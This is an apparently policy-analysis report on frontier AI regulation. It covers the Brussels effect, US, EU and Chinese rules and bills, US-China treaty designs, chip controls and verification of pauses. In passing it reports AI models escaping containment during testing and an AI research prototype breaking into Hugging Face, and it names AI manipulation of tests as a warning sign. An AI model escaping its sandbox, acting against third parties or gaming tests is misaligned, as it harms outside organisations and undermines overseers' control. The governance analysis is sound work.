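Bradford lists five conditions for the Brussels effect, and frontier AI meets them only in part.

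| Condition | How far frontier AI meets it |
|---|---|
| A large market | Mostly. The EU has about 450 million fairly wealthy consumers. |
| A capable regulator | Partly. The Commission has strong legal powers, but Chatham House puts the budget for enforcing and implementing the AI Act at just €1 billion. |
| The political will for strict rules | Less than when the EU passed the Act |
| Companies can't escape by moving | Yes for sales to Europeans, no for training |
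| Companies can't cheaply treat markets differently | It depends on the duty |

Whether a rule changes products abroad often depends on how easily companies can make a separate version for the market it covers. When the EU required phones to use a common charging port, Apple changed its new iPhones worldwide because making two kinds of phone would have been expensive. When another EU law required Apple to allow rival app stores, Apple at first changed the software only for European users.

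Suppose a developer earns 20% of its revenue in Europe and sells each model for six months before replacing it. A European rule then adds a month of checks before release. Waiting a month everywhere would cost the developer a sixth of the model's revenue, or about 17%, which is less than the 20% it would lose by leaving Europe. But if it can delay only the European release, it loses just 3.3%. Europe's market is therefore large enough to make the developer comply there, but not to change what it does elsewhere. Meta also treated Europe separately in 2024, when it withheld some open-weight models from the EU because of regulatory uncertainty.

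Rules about how a developer makes a model are more likely to have effects abroad. A developer can't protect a model's weights from theft only in Europe. If it tests the model for dangerous abilities before selling it there, it has the results for every other market too. Chatham House's finding that the Brussels effect has yet to materialize in AI mainly concerns governments that declined to copy the Act. Companies may still have changed their practices, which outsiders can't easily observe.

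### Evidence from labour, environmental and shipping rules

Studies of workers' rights find both upward and downward pressure on standards. *Trade-Based Diffusion of Labor Rights* (Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash, 2009) examined 90 developing countries from 1986 to 2002. Countries that exported to places with strong labour laws tended to have stronger laws themselves, but the link with actual treatment of workers was weaker. *A Race to the Bottom in Labor Standards?* (Davies and Vadlamannati, 2013) found that countries tended to lower their standards when competing countries did, and that the effect was stronger in enforcement than in law.

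These findings are correlations, and trading partners may resemble each other for other reasons. Still, the two studies together suggest that foreign customers improve the laws a country writes, while competition for investment weakens enforcement. A race to the bottom in AI could therefore show up in how often regulators investigate and fine companies, as well as in what the law requires.

In *Trade Competition and Pollution Standards* (1999), the political scientist Gareth Porter argued that "race to the bottom" misdescribed environmental rules. Rich countries showed little sign of cutting their standards to compete. The problem was in industrializing countries, where governments with weak standards feared losing exports if they raised them. He called this being "stuck at the bottom". The phrase describes frontier AI well, since most governments had few rules to repeal when competition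 intensified. Counting repealed laws would miss most of the damage, which consists of rules that governments never adopted.

Shipping shows how countries can enforce standards on foreigners. A shipowner can register a vessel in almost any country, and some countries attract owners with low fees and light supervision. In 1982, 14 European maritime authorities agreed to inspect foreign ships in their ports against international safety and pollution standards. The scheme now has nearly twice as many members and carries out about 17,000 inspections a year. Inspectors detain roughly one ship in 25 until the owner fixes the defects, and ports can ban repeat offenders. Ships registered in countries that never joined the relevant treaty get no better treatment.

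A single country can also act before there is an international rule. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, the US Congress passed a law in 1990 that gradually required tankers calling at American ports to have double hulls. Tanker owners could hardly avoid the rule, because a ship can't change its hull when it leaves American waters. The IMO adopted an international requirement in 1992.

Port inspections work because cargo ships have to enter ports and because inspectors apply detailed standards that many countries already accept. AI has no equivalent set of standards. Some ships escape inspection, such as the old tankers with obscure owners that carry Russian oil and avoid European ports. Open-weight models escape national rules more easily, because users can download them from anywhere.

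### Whether dropping rules buys security

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Abiri accepts the aim of national security but rejects all three assumptions needed to conclude that deregulation achieves it: that extra speed brings a lasting lead, that regulation slows developers substantially, and that racing ahead without safeguards makes the country safer overall.

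Abiri argues that a lead in AI is unlikely to last, citing how quickly Chinese models caught up on test scores. But a supporter of deregulation can use the same evidence to argue that if the lead is only a few months, a rule that delays the leading developers by a few months could eliminate it. Short leads also make speed less valuable only if they stay short, and even a small advantage could grow if AI systems begin to build their successors much faster. Abiri's evidence from the past can't rule that out.

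The argument about safeguards is stronger. Abiri divides the dangers into cyberattacks and misinformation in the near term, help with biological weapons in the medium term, and loss of control over AI in the long term. The summer's breaches have since supported part of the argument, because better containment would have protected the victims regardless of what China did.

Misuse is different, because an attacker can choose the least protected model available. If an American law makes American models refuse to help with a cyberattack, it delays the attacker only until an equally capable model without those safeguards appears. The best open-weight models are about four months behind the frontier, so the delay is about four months. Defenders can fix many software flaws in that time, but one country's law can't prevent the misuse indefinitely.

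Abiri also argues that deregulation by every country leaves all of them more vulnerable, and concludes that the only way to win is to stay out of the race. That premise alone doesn't support the conclusion. In the first two-firm example, both firms lost when both cut corners, but a firm that was careful alone did even worse. A country gains from regulating alone if the rule prevents enough harm at home to outweigh any loss of competitive position. Such a gain is plausible for rules on containing models during tests and protecting weights from theft, since these measures cost little compared with a serious accident, but it is much less certain for a long pause.

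### The rules in force and the bills in Congress

Most existing rules apply when a company offers a model to customers, and few limit what it may do beforehand.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Development and internal use | Release or sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Coverage disputed because of a research exemption | Testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Large developers report catastrophic risks from internal use | Developers publish information about each new model |
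| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No approval needed | Disclosure and incident reports |
| China's generative AI measures | In force | Exempt if the service isn't offered to the public in China | Security assessment and registration |
| SAFE AI Act | Draft in Congress | Government tests before internal use; possible limits on capability growth | Government can block release |
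| MONITOR Act | Bill in Congress | No direct limit on pace | Government approval required |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Bill in Congress | No direct limit on pace | Government can block dangerous models |

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine developers up to 3% of annual worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. The summer's breaches are the first serious test of these powers. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, including whether the breaches had affected organizations in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

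When the inquiry became public, lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered the incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the models were being tested when they escaped. But the Act also requires developers of the most capable models to assess risks that may come from development, and the exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. If the companies win this argument, a European regulator will have little power over a model until it goes on the market.

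Even the maximum fine looks small compared with the incentives in a close race. In the earlier race model, deterring a company slightly behind the leader took a fine of 70% of the value of winning if the company had a 50% chance of getting caught. If winning were worth only one year's sales, a fine of 3% of sales would be 3% of that value, less than a twentieth of the fine needed. Closing the European market to a company that earned 20% of its sales there would cost it 20% of that value in a year, which is a much stronger threat but still not enough.

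American states have more leverage than their size suggests, because most of the leading developers are based in California and none of them wants to give up customers in New York. But the states' laws mostly require disclosure. In September 2026, the main sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws admitted in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) that AI was "likely to exceed the current speed of government action". They called on developers to negotiate a pacing agreement that outsiders could verify, but said it shouldn't replace government action. Without an antitrust exemption, such an agreement could also expose the companies to lawsuits.

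The federal government could override the state laws, and for much of 2026 it seemed likely to try. The Justice Department joined a lawsuit by xAI against Colorado's law on discrimination by algorithms, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that a draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have blocked certain state AI laws for three years. In July the two representatives proposed the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsors said would avoid a patchwork of state rules.

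Fear of China doesn't always outweigh support for regulation. By December, none of the three main bills in Congress overrode stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. It came after the breaches at outside companies, and voters were worried too. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% of Americans said it would be good to slow AI development (*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, The Straits Times, 2026).

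All three bills would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before each release of an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. Both the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act would rely on independent organizations to check the models.

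The SAFE AI Act would go further by placing government evaluators inside companies to test models before anyone uses them, even internally. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think the center could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties, as happened at Hugging Face. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announced in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that the law would include civil penalties and let states set stricter rules.

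Under the SAFE AI Act, the government could issue emergency orders to stop a model almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would start only after 18 months, more than twice China's average lag of seven months. The bill has only one Republican sponsor.

Until Congress acts, the federal government is relying on the voluntary White House accord. In December its six signatories agreed to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the year. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories also promised to have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January, but that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

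China's main domestic rules for AI models date from August 2023. A company that offers a generative AI service to the Chinese public must register it, and if the service could influence public opinion, the company must first carry out a security assessment. Much of the required testing concerns political content, discrimination and false information. The rules exempt companies and research institutes that develop a model without offering it to the public in China. They give the authorities strong control over which chatbots people can use, but not over the pace or safety of frontier research.

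### How activity escapes national rules

Internal use is the largest gap in most of these rules. A rule that only delays release may even lead a developer to keep stronger models internal for longer, where customers and outside researchers can't find their faults. Requiring approval before release would not have stopped OpenAI's research prototype from breaking into Hugging Face.

National rules are harder to enforce on open-weight models. The AI Act treats some open models more leniently, but not the most capable ones, so a Chinese developer that offers one of those in the EU has to comply. But if the developer has no offices, staff or paying customers there, the Commission has little it can seize or shut down, and Europeans can download the model from a site in another country. Governments can still regulate the companies that host the model or build products on it, though this protects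 ordinary customers better than it stops criminals.

A developer can also train a model abroad without moving its staff, because engineers can control rented chips remotely. A law that covers only domestic data centres gives developers a reason to do this. Lawmakers can avoid the problem by regulating the company instead. California's compute threshold, for example, counts computing operations wherever they take place.

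That solution doesn't reach foreign developers that rent chips in third countries, and even physical chips are hard to trace. In December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. Hashim and colleagues report that Huang said he had been unaware of it.

### Whether it is enough to bind domestic developers

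Congress can regulate all five of the main American developers. If they are weeks apart while the best Chinese developer is seven months behind, most of the immediate pressure on them to cut safety work comes from each other. A national minimum safety standard could remove much of that pressure without China's consent. Some requirements would also help the United States keep its lead. Better protection of model weights, for example, would make it harder for a foreign rival to catch up by stealing them.

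How much a rule shortens the American lead depends on the kind of rule. If every new model needs an extra month of testing, the developer can work on the next model during that month. Each release comes a month later than it otherwise would, but the delays don't add up, so a seven-month lead falls to six and stays there. A rule that slows development itself keeps shortening the lead every month. If American progress slows by a fraction s while Chinese progress continues at its old pace, a lead of L months lasts L ÷ s months.

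| American slowdown | A seven-month lead lasts | A four-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70 months | 40 months |
| 25% | 28 months | 16 months |
| 50% | 14 months | 8 months |

Chinese developers also learn from American models, so slowing American developers would probably slow Chinese ones too. If Chinese progress slowed by half as much as American progress, the American lead would last twice as long as it would if Chinese progress did not slow. On these figures, Congress could require serious testing and even a modest slowdown for several years before China caught up.

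One argument against acting alone is that the size of the lead is uncertain. Estimates range from about four to seven months depending on the test and the models, and a secret Chinese project could be more advanced than China's public models. The formula also assumes steady progress. If better AI speeds up AI research, the slower country also loses some of that speedup, and its lead could disappear much sooner. Investors and researchers might move to foreign rivals once those rivals seemed likely to win.

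A Chinese lead could also make the world less safe if Chinese developers were less careful. If American models were released late or restricted, customers could switch to open-weight Chinese ones, and an American regulator would then supervise a shrinking share of the models in use. In some of Gan's calculations, a domestic rule raises the global risk of catastrophe. China might also respond to an American slowdown by speeding up and taking more risks.

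These objections are weak against a month of testing, since the delay would be shorter than even a four-month lead. They are much stronger against a rule that halves the speed of development, which could use up the same lead in eight months unless China slowed down too.

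## Whether rival states would join an agreement and stay in it

A joint slowdown would ease the American and Chinese governments' fear of falling behind, but each would have to want the agreement when it signed and still want it years later, when its own developers might be close to a breakthrough. Whether each would depends partly on what it would do if it were certain the other had stopped.

### Two views of the race between states

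The race between states may be a prisoner's dilemma, like the first two-firm example. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather stop if it were sure its rival would stop too. If so, diplomats would have to change what the two governments expect of each other, which is easier than changing what they want.

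Suppose a state values winning safely at 1, losing at −1 and a joint stop at 0. If either state races, there is some chance of a disaster, which both states value at −9. A state that puts this chance at 2% expects 0.98 − 0.02 × 9 = 0.80 from racing if its rival does not race, so it races. If it puts the chance at 20%, it expects 0.80 − 0.20 × 9 = −1.00 and would rather stop.

| Believed chance of disaster | Value of racing while the rival stops | How sure of its rival the state must be before it stops |
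|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.80 | It races even if it is certain |
| 11% | −0.10 | 90% |
| 20% | −1.00 | 44% |
| 50% | −4.00 | 11% |

The last column assumes that the states are evenly matched and that a second racer adds no danger. If one state had a lead, the figures would change, as they do in the model by Roussel and colleagues. The game changes at a 10% chance of disaster because disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good. If disaster were 99 times as bad, the game would change at 1%.

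Two governments with identical aims can therefore face different strategic games if their advisers disagree about the danger. A treaty would then need a penalty to keep the government that sees little danger complying, while the other would need only evidence that its rival was complying. A state in a trust dilemma may also race if it is close to the threshold, because cooperating could require it to be 90% sure that its rival will comply, and few governments are that sure.

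Katzke and Futerman think that if superintelligence would give its first owner decisive military power, a state about to lose the race has a reason to attack before that happens. Rendall and colleagues likewise warn that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war. The risk of war exists even if the technology proves easy to control. But a government can believe without contradiction that the prize is large, that control is easy and that its rival won't dare to attack, and for that government the race is still a prisoner's dilemma.

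A third game, called Chicken, can arise if a second racer adds a lot of danger. Suppose one racing state creates a 5% chance of disaster and two create a 20% chance. With the same values as before, racing alone is worth 0.50, so each state is tempted to race. But if its rival is already racing, a state does better to stand aside (−1.40) than to join in (−1.80). Each government therefore has a reason to look committed to racing, for instance by announcing enormous data centres, so that the other gives way. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) cites work that treats Chicken, the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma as different ranges of the same payoffs.

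In public, the American government mostly talks as if it were in a prisoner's dilemma. President Trump has said that beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Chinese leaders talk more about keeping AI under control, but they also have more to gain from a halt, because it would stop the United States, which is ahead. Neither government's public statements are good evidence of what it would do, since a government that feared a disaster might hide its fear to get better terms.

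### How the ozone treaty enforced itself

The economist Scott Barrett calls a treaty self-enforcing if no member would do better by leaving it. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), he explained why such treaties seldom achieve much. In his model, only a few countries join when cooperation would benefit them most, because that is also when each gains the most by staying out while the others comply.

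In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Barrett described how the Montreal Protocol of 1987 avoided this trap. Its members agreed to phase down CFCs and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and to stop buying them from countries outside the treaty. Later they also agreed to stop selling the chemicals to those countries and to refuse products from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Each new member shrank the market left to outsiders. The threat to restrict trade was believable because members gained by carrying it out, since CFC factories could otherwise have moved to countries that hadn't joined.

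Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the members set up a fund to pay for their switch to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The members also kept tightening the requirements. At first, industrial countries had to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 the members changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996.

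The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances restricts trade in those substances with states that haven't joined, and every member of the United Nations has since joined. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases had no comparable penalty, and Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011, when its emissions were far above its limit.

But the ozone treaty also addressed an easier problem. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States by about $1.4 trillion if it acted alone and $3.6 trillion under the treaty, at a cost of $21 billion either way. The United States therefore wanted to cut CFCs whatever other countries did, and it was in neither dilemma. Chemical companies could also develop substitutes that cooled a refrigerator just as well, whereas a government that gives up a more capable AI model has no equally capable substitute.

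### What carries over to chips and models

The trade limits seem to carry over best to AI. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them, so a coalition that included their home countries could deny chips to outsiders. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals for AI treaties and cites a finding that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and have enforcement mechanisms. One proposal it discusses would have an international body certify countries that meet AI safety standards. To be certified, a country would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

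Open-weight models are much harder to keep out than refrigerators. The threat to withhold chips is weak for a different reason. The United States already limits chip sales to China, so China would want to know what it would get by joining. Members of the ozone treaty had no reason to keep boycotting a country after it joined, but the United States would have a reason to keep limiting chip sales, since fewer chips keep China behind. China might therefore doubt that the chips would arrive after it signed.

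Countries far from the frontier give up little by promising not to build frontier models, so leading states could win them over by offering access to AI or data centres on their territory. Rewarding China in this way is much riskier. The most valuable reward would be advanced chips, and every chip would help China move faster if it later left the agreement.

An AI treaty would need adjustable limits more than the ozone treaty did. Scholefield and colleagues found that proposals for international compute thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, and that some include revisions every year or even every couple of months. The ozone treaty's members had years between changes. They could also tolerate some cheating because a small illegal factory did only a little extra damage, whereas a single secret AI project could defeat the agreement's purpose.

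### Three treaty designs

Three proposals differ in how they would restrict AI development. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, would halt nearly all frontier development, possibly for decades. They presented their plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would let development continue unless auditors found an unacceptable risk. In Plan A, a scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, the two powers develop AI at a shared pace and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

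| Design | Trigger | Members | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | A ban on training above 10²⁴ operations; approval and monitoring above 10²² | A coalition led by the US and China that aims to cover every country | Sanctions, then other means of disrupting a project |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Audits above a compute threshold; a pause if the risk is unacceptable | Must include the US and China | Each state enforces the rules on its own developers |
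| Plan A | A capability ceiling that both powers raise together | The US and China, with other countries mostly as observers | Each power can destroy the other's AI computing capacity |

The plan by Scher and colleagues is the strictest. The 100,000-chip cluster that would take about three days to reach the EU's compute threshold would reach the plan's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours. The plan would also forbid anyone to keep chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s outside monitored sites. At the same speed per chip, 16 chips would need about five years to reach the limit. To keep the limit from becoming outdated, the plan would restrict research on better algorithms.

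Scher and colleagues want every country covered because they expect partial agreements to delay development only briefly. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only the United States and China paused, the next competitor would catch up within a couple of years. They admit that their plan gives up the American lead and that the political will for it doesn't exist, so they propose building up to it in stages, starting with confidence-building and transparency. Their penalties are more convincing against a small country than against either superpower, because the sanctions would depend on both superpowers' cooperation.

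The Conditional AI Safety Treaty requires less of its members, since developers can proceed with a model that passes its audits. Government AI safety institutes would set the threshold and judge the risk, and accredited private firms could audit security and management. But each government would have to stop its own developers, and it could pressure its institute to be lenient. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and shared benefits the most promising incentives, but their list of treaty provisions includes neither.

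*Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) describes an agreement meant to work without trust between the United States and China. The two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, find about 98.5% of existing ones and move them to data centres that both could audit. China might agree because it shares some American fears and because an enforced tie is better than losing. Existing companies would still train and sell models, and the two countries would pause AI development in the mid-2030s at roughly the level of the best human minds.

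The forum post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has an extreme penalty but no procedure for settling disputes. In one scene, a Chinese company discovers how to make models learn on the job, American regulators want to ban the method, and the two presidents settle the matter by bargaining and threatening each other. The post also questions whether the threat of destruction would work as it does with nuclear weapons, since experts may disagree about whether a training method is dangerous, whereas radar can show that a missile is coming. A country that depended less on AI could also gain by destroying both sides' computing capacity.

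One of the plan's authors replied that transparency and mutual deterrence would still improve on the present situation, and invited suggestions for a better procedure. The author also conceded that China would have less reason to want a deal if it caught up, though the United States would then have more. The objection about procedure is still strong, because neither power would destroy the most valuable part of its economy over one suspicious training run, so small violations would go unpunished. Threats of smaller penalties, such as holding back a shipment of chips, would be more believable.

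### Whether members would stay

*Introducing Plan A* cites two discouraging precedents. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026 after Russia had suspended it. The United States left the Iran deal in 2018 even though inspectors kept reporting that Iran was complying. Inspections can reassure a government that its rival is complying, but they can't stop a new president from deciding that the deal is a bad one.

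Plan A estimates a 3% to 15% chance of something like it happening, and a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years, according to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. Friedman objects that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change that the policy needs.

Doubts about whether an agreement will last can also bring it down. A 48% risk of collapse over ten years is about 6% a year, which gives the agreement an average life of 16 years. Suppose the agreement is worth 0.1 a year to a state that could gain 0.80 by breaking it, like the state in the first row of the earlier table. Sixteen years are worth 1.6, so the state stays in. If the state thinks the agreement has a 30% chance of collapsing each year, the average life falls to about three years, worth 0.3, and the state does better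 by breaking the agreement first. States can therefore keep an agreement even in a prisoner's dilemma if they expect it to last.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met three times in 2026 before December. After the September summit in Washington, both governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with its next meeting due by November. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Berkowitz notes that the announcement left unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would have to tell the other.

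The Trump-Xi summit produced no binding agreement on AI. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) quotes US trade representative Jamieson Greer as saying there were "no specific new AI developments". Trump said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI as it was, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

The leaders met again on November 19 in Shenzhen, China. Trump told NBC they had agreed that it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed, and wouldn't allow, strong regulations meant to control and suppress the technology.

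Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more specific result, saying Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). Xi and President Biden had agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so the new statement would extend that idea to other military action. The new commitment has little effect on the race to build better models, because a developer can keep to it without doing any more safety testing.

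Two American officials gave these accounts of Shenzhen in television interviews. Neither mentioned a limit on training or capability, a common testing standard, inspections or a penalty. The year's diplomacy gave the two governments ways to talk during a crisis, which could keep an accident from turning into a conflict, but it gave their developers no reason to put more effort into safety.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department announced new chip restrictions. They took effect on the day of the meeting and require licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips abroad without importing them.

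### Chip controls as leverage

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They want the United States to threaten throttling to get a deal that binds both countries. Chip controls are the most obvious way to carry out that threat.

A bargaining example shows what this could achieve. Suppose an agreement would give the two countries benefits worth 1 to divide. If they race instead, the winner gets 1, but there is a 10% chance of a disaster in which each loses 1. The United States has a 70% chance of winning a race without disaster, and throttling would raise that chance to 90%. Neither country will accept less from a deal than it expects from racing.

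| | Racing is worth to China | Racing is worth to the US | What China could get from a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without throttling | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.17 to 0.47 |
| With throttling | −0.01 | 0.71 | 0 to 0.29 |

Throttling moves the terms of a deal in America's favor but doesn't create more room for one. If the United States refused to offer China more than 0.1, throttling would turn China's certain refusal into a possible acceptance, but if the United States had already been willing to offer 0.3, throttling would only make its offer less generous. The threat of throttling therefore helps most when China is holding out because it thinks it can do better by racing.

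China must also believe that the controls would end if it signed. Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that American labs needed to maintain their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. Controls that serve this purpose are hard to trade away, because the United States would want to keep them even after a deal. To China, they look like another reason to race. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself threaten another, and both end up less secure.

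It is unclear how much pressure the controls exert. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses overseas access entirely. That would be a serious setback for a company close to the frontier. However, Bessent also said that China had ordered few of the H200s it was allowed to buy, because it was trying to build its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind. If China is willing to give up better chips now to become independent, the threat weakens as its own industry improves.

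### Agreeing on when to stop

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026), a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, thinks the two governments should agree in advance on warning signs and on what each must slow or pause when they appear, rather than negotiate a permanent speed limit. The signs could include AI systems doing much more AI research by themselves, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, and a sharp rise in computing power. The agreement is meant to make cheating detectable and damaging enough to the cheater that each side prefers to comply. Neither has to share the other's views on privacy, censorship or the military use of AI.

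This approach has the advantage of asking governments to agree only about disasters that both want to avoid. But the terms of a pause would determine who ends up ahead. Suppose both countries must pause for six months when their AI reaches a certain level, and the United States gets there seven months before China. The United States will resume work a month before China has to stop, and its lead will be seven months again after China's pause. If the pause instead lasts until adequate safeguards exist, with no time limit, China can catch up to that level and the American lead disappears. If both must stop on the same date, China stays behind for as long as the pause lasts.

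The United States would probably resist an open-ended pause, and China would probably resist one with a common date. A pause of fixed length is a possible compromise, but each government would have to stop work for months while its rival continued. A government might refuse to pause first if it suspected that its rival would ignore the warning sign when the rival's turn came.

Wagman once chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), whose international rules don't depend on a treaty. FATF members assess each other's defences against money laundering, and FATF publishes lists of countries with serious failings. Banks elsewhere then treat those countries with more caution, so a listing is expensive. However, FATF has never listed the United States or China, the countries an AI agreement most needs to discipline. Both depend on foreign banks much less than smaller countries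 do.

### Cooperation without a slowdown

Some supporters of cooperation don't expect the race to slow. Zhang and Du (2026), in *The US and China cannot slow the AI race*, describe the two countries as stuck in a prisoner's dilemma but see a shared interest in containing cyber incidents before they spread through common software, supply chains and third countries. The United States could cooperate on this without trusting China, sharing its frontier models or slowing its own development.

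Such cooperation is more realistic than a pause because neither side has to give up its position in the race. An incident channel also becomes more useful as AI agents act more independently, since a government that detects an attack from a Chinese or American company may not know whether anyone ordered it. Still, Zhang and Du acknowledge that whoever reports a failure bears the burden of doing so and may reveal weaknesses to attackers. The narrow approach also does little to reduce the competitive pressure on safety effort.

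The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, wanted the September talks to go further. Its report *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) called for the two governments to define urgent safety concerns and share AI research. These steps could make pacing possible later. The two approaches are compatible, because a working incident channel might give each government some evidence of whether the other keeps small promises.

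NIPP (2026), an American national security think tank, argues that China has repeatedly accepted the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to prevent others from enforcing the obligations. It therefore expects rules on AI, especially those China proposes, to do little to reduce the rivalry and mostly hold back the United States. This is a good reason to reject an agreement that relies on promises, but a weaker objection to one that delivers its benefits in stages, such as a limited number of chips after each successful inspection, because a government that stopped complying would also stop receiving them. China could ask for the same protection, since it saw the United States leave the Iran deal.

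## Whether cheating can be detected in time

A government that pauses needs to know whether its rival has paused too. A breakout is a secret advance by one party while the others keep to an agreement. The response window is the time the other parties have to detect a breakout and act before the violator benefits. Inspectors need to find convincing evidence within that window, even if they miss some violations. Two Cold War treaties show how much their chances of doing so depend on what the agreement limits.

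### Missiles and microbes

Soviet objections to on-site inspections held up arms control for much of the Cold War. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts that the agreements of the early 1970s therefore relied on satellites, seismographs and intelligence. The Soviet Union later accepted inspections. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which it signed with the United States in 1991, limited each side to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, under agreed counting rules. Each side declared where its weapons were, and the other sent inspectors to count them, sometimes at short notice. Inspectors also watched the gates of certain missile factories around the clock.

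These checks worked because missiles are large, few factories can make them, and a missile changed little in the year after inspectors counted it. Small violations also mattered little, because ten hidden missiles would hardly have changed the balance between two arsenals of thousands of warheads.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, banned a whole class of weapons but didn't provide for inspections. The Soviet Union helped write it, then secretly expanded its weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but couldn't prove it, partly because vaccine laboratories and weapons laboratories use much of the same equipment. A Soviet scientist who defected in 1989 revealed the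 scale of the programme, and Russia admitted the violation in 1992.

An AI agreement would partly resemble both treaties. Advanced chips come from a few factories, so inspectors can count them. But a better training method may exist only in a few researchers' heads and files, and it can make the same chips far more dangerous.

### What inspectors would have to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that each country uses its declared chips as it says, and that it has no undeclared ones. That means checking chips, data centres, training runs and, if the agreement restricts research, researchers.

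| Method | What it can show | What it misses | Available in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | What a country admits to having | Whatever it leaves out | Yes, but no treaty requires them |
| Chip counts | How many chips factories made and who bought them | Smuggled chips and older ones with no known owner | Partly, from company records |
| Data-centre inspections | Whether declared chips are where they should be | Undeclared sites | Feasible, but no agreement allows them |
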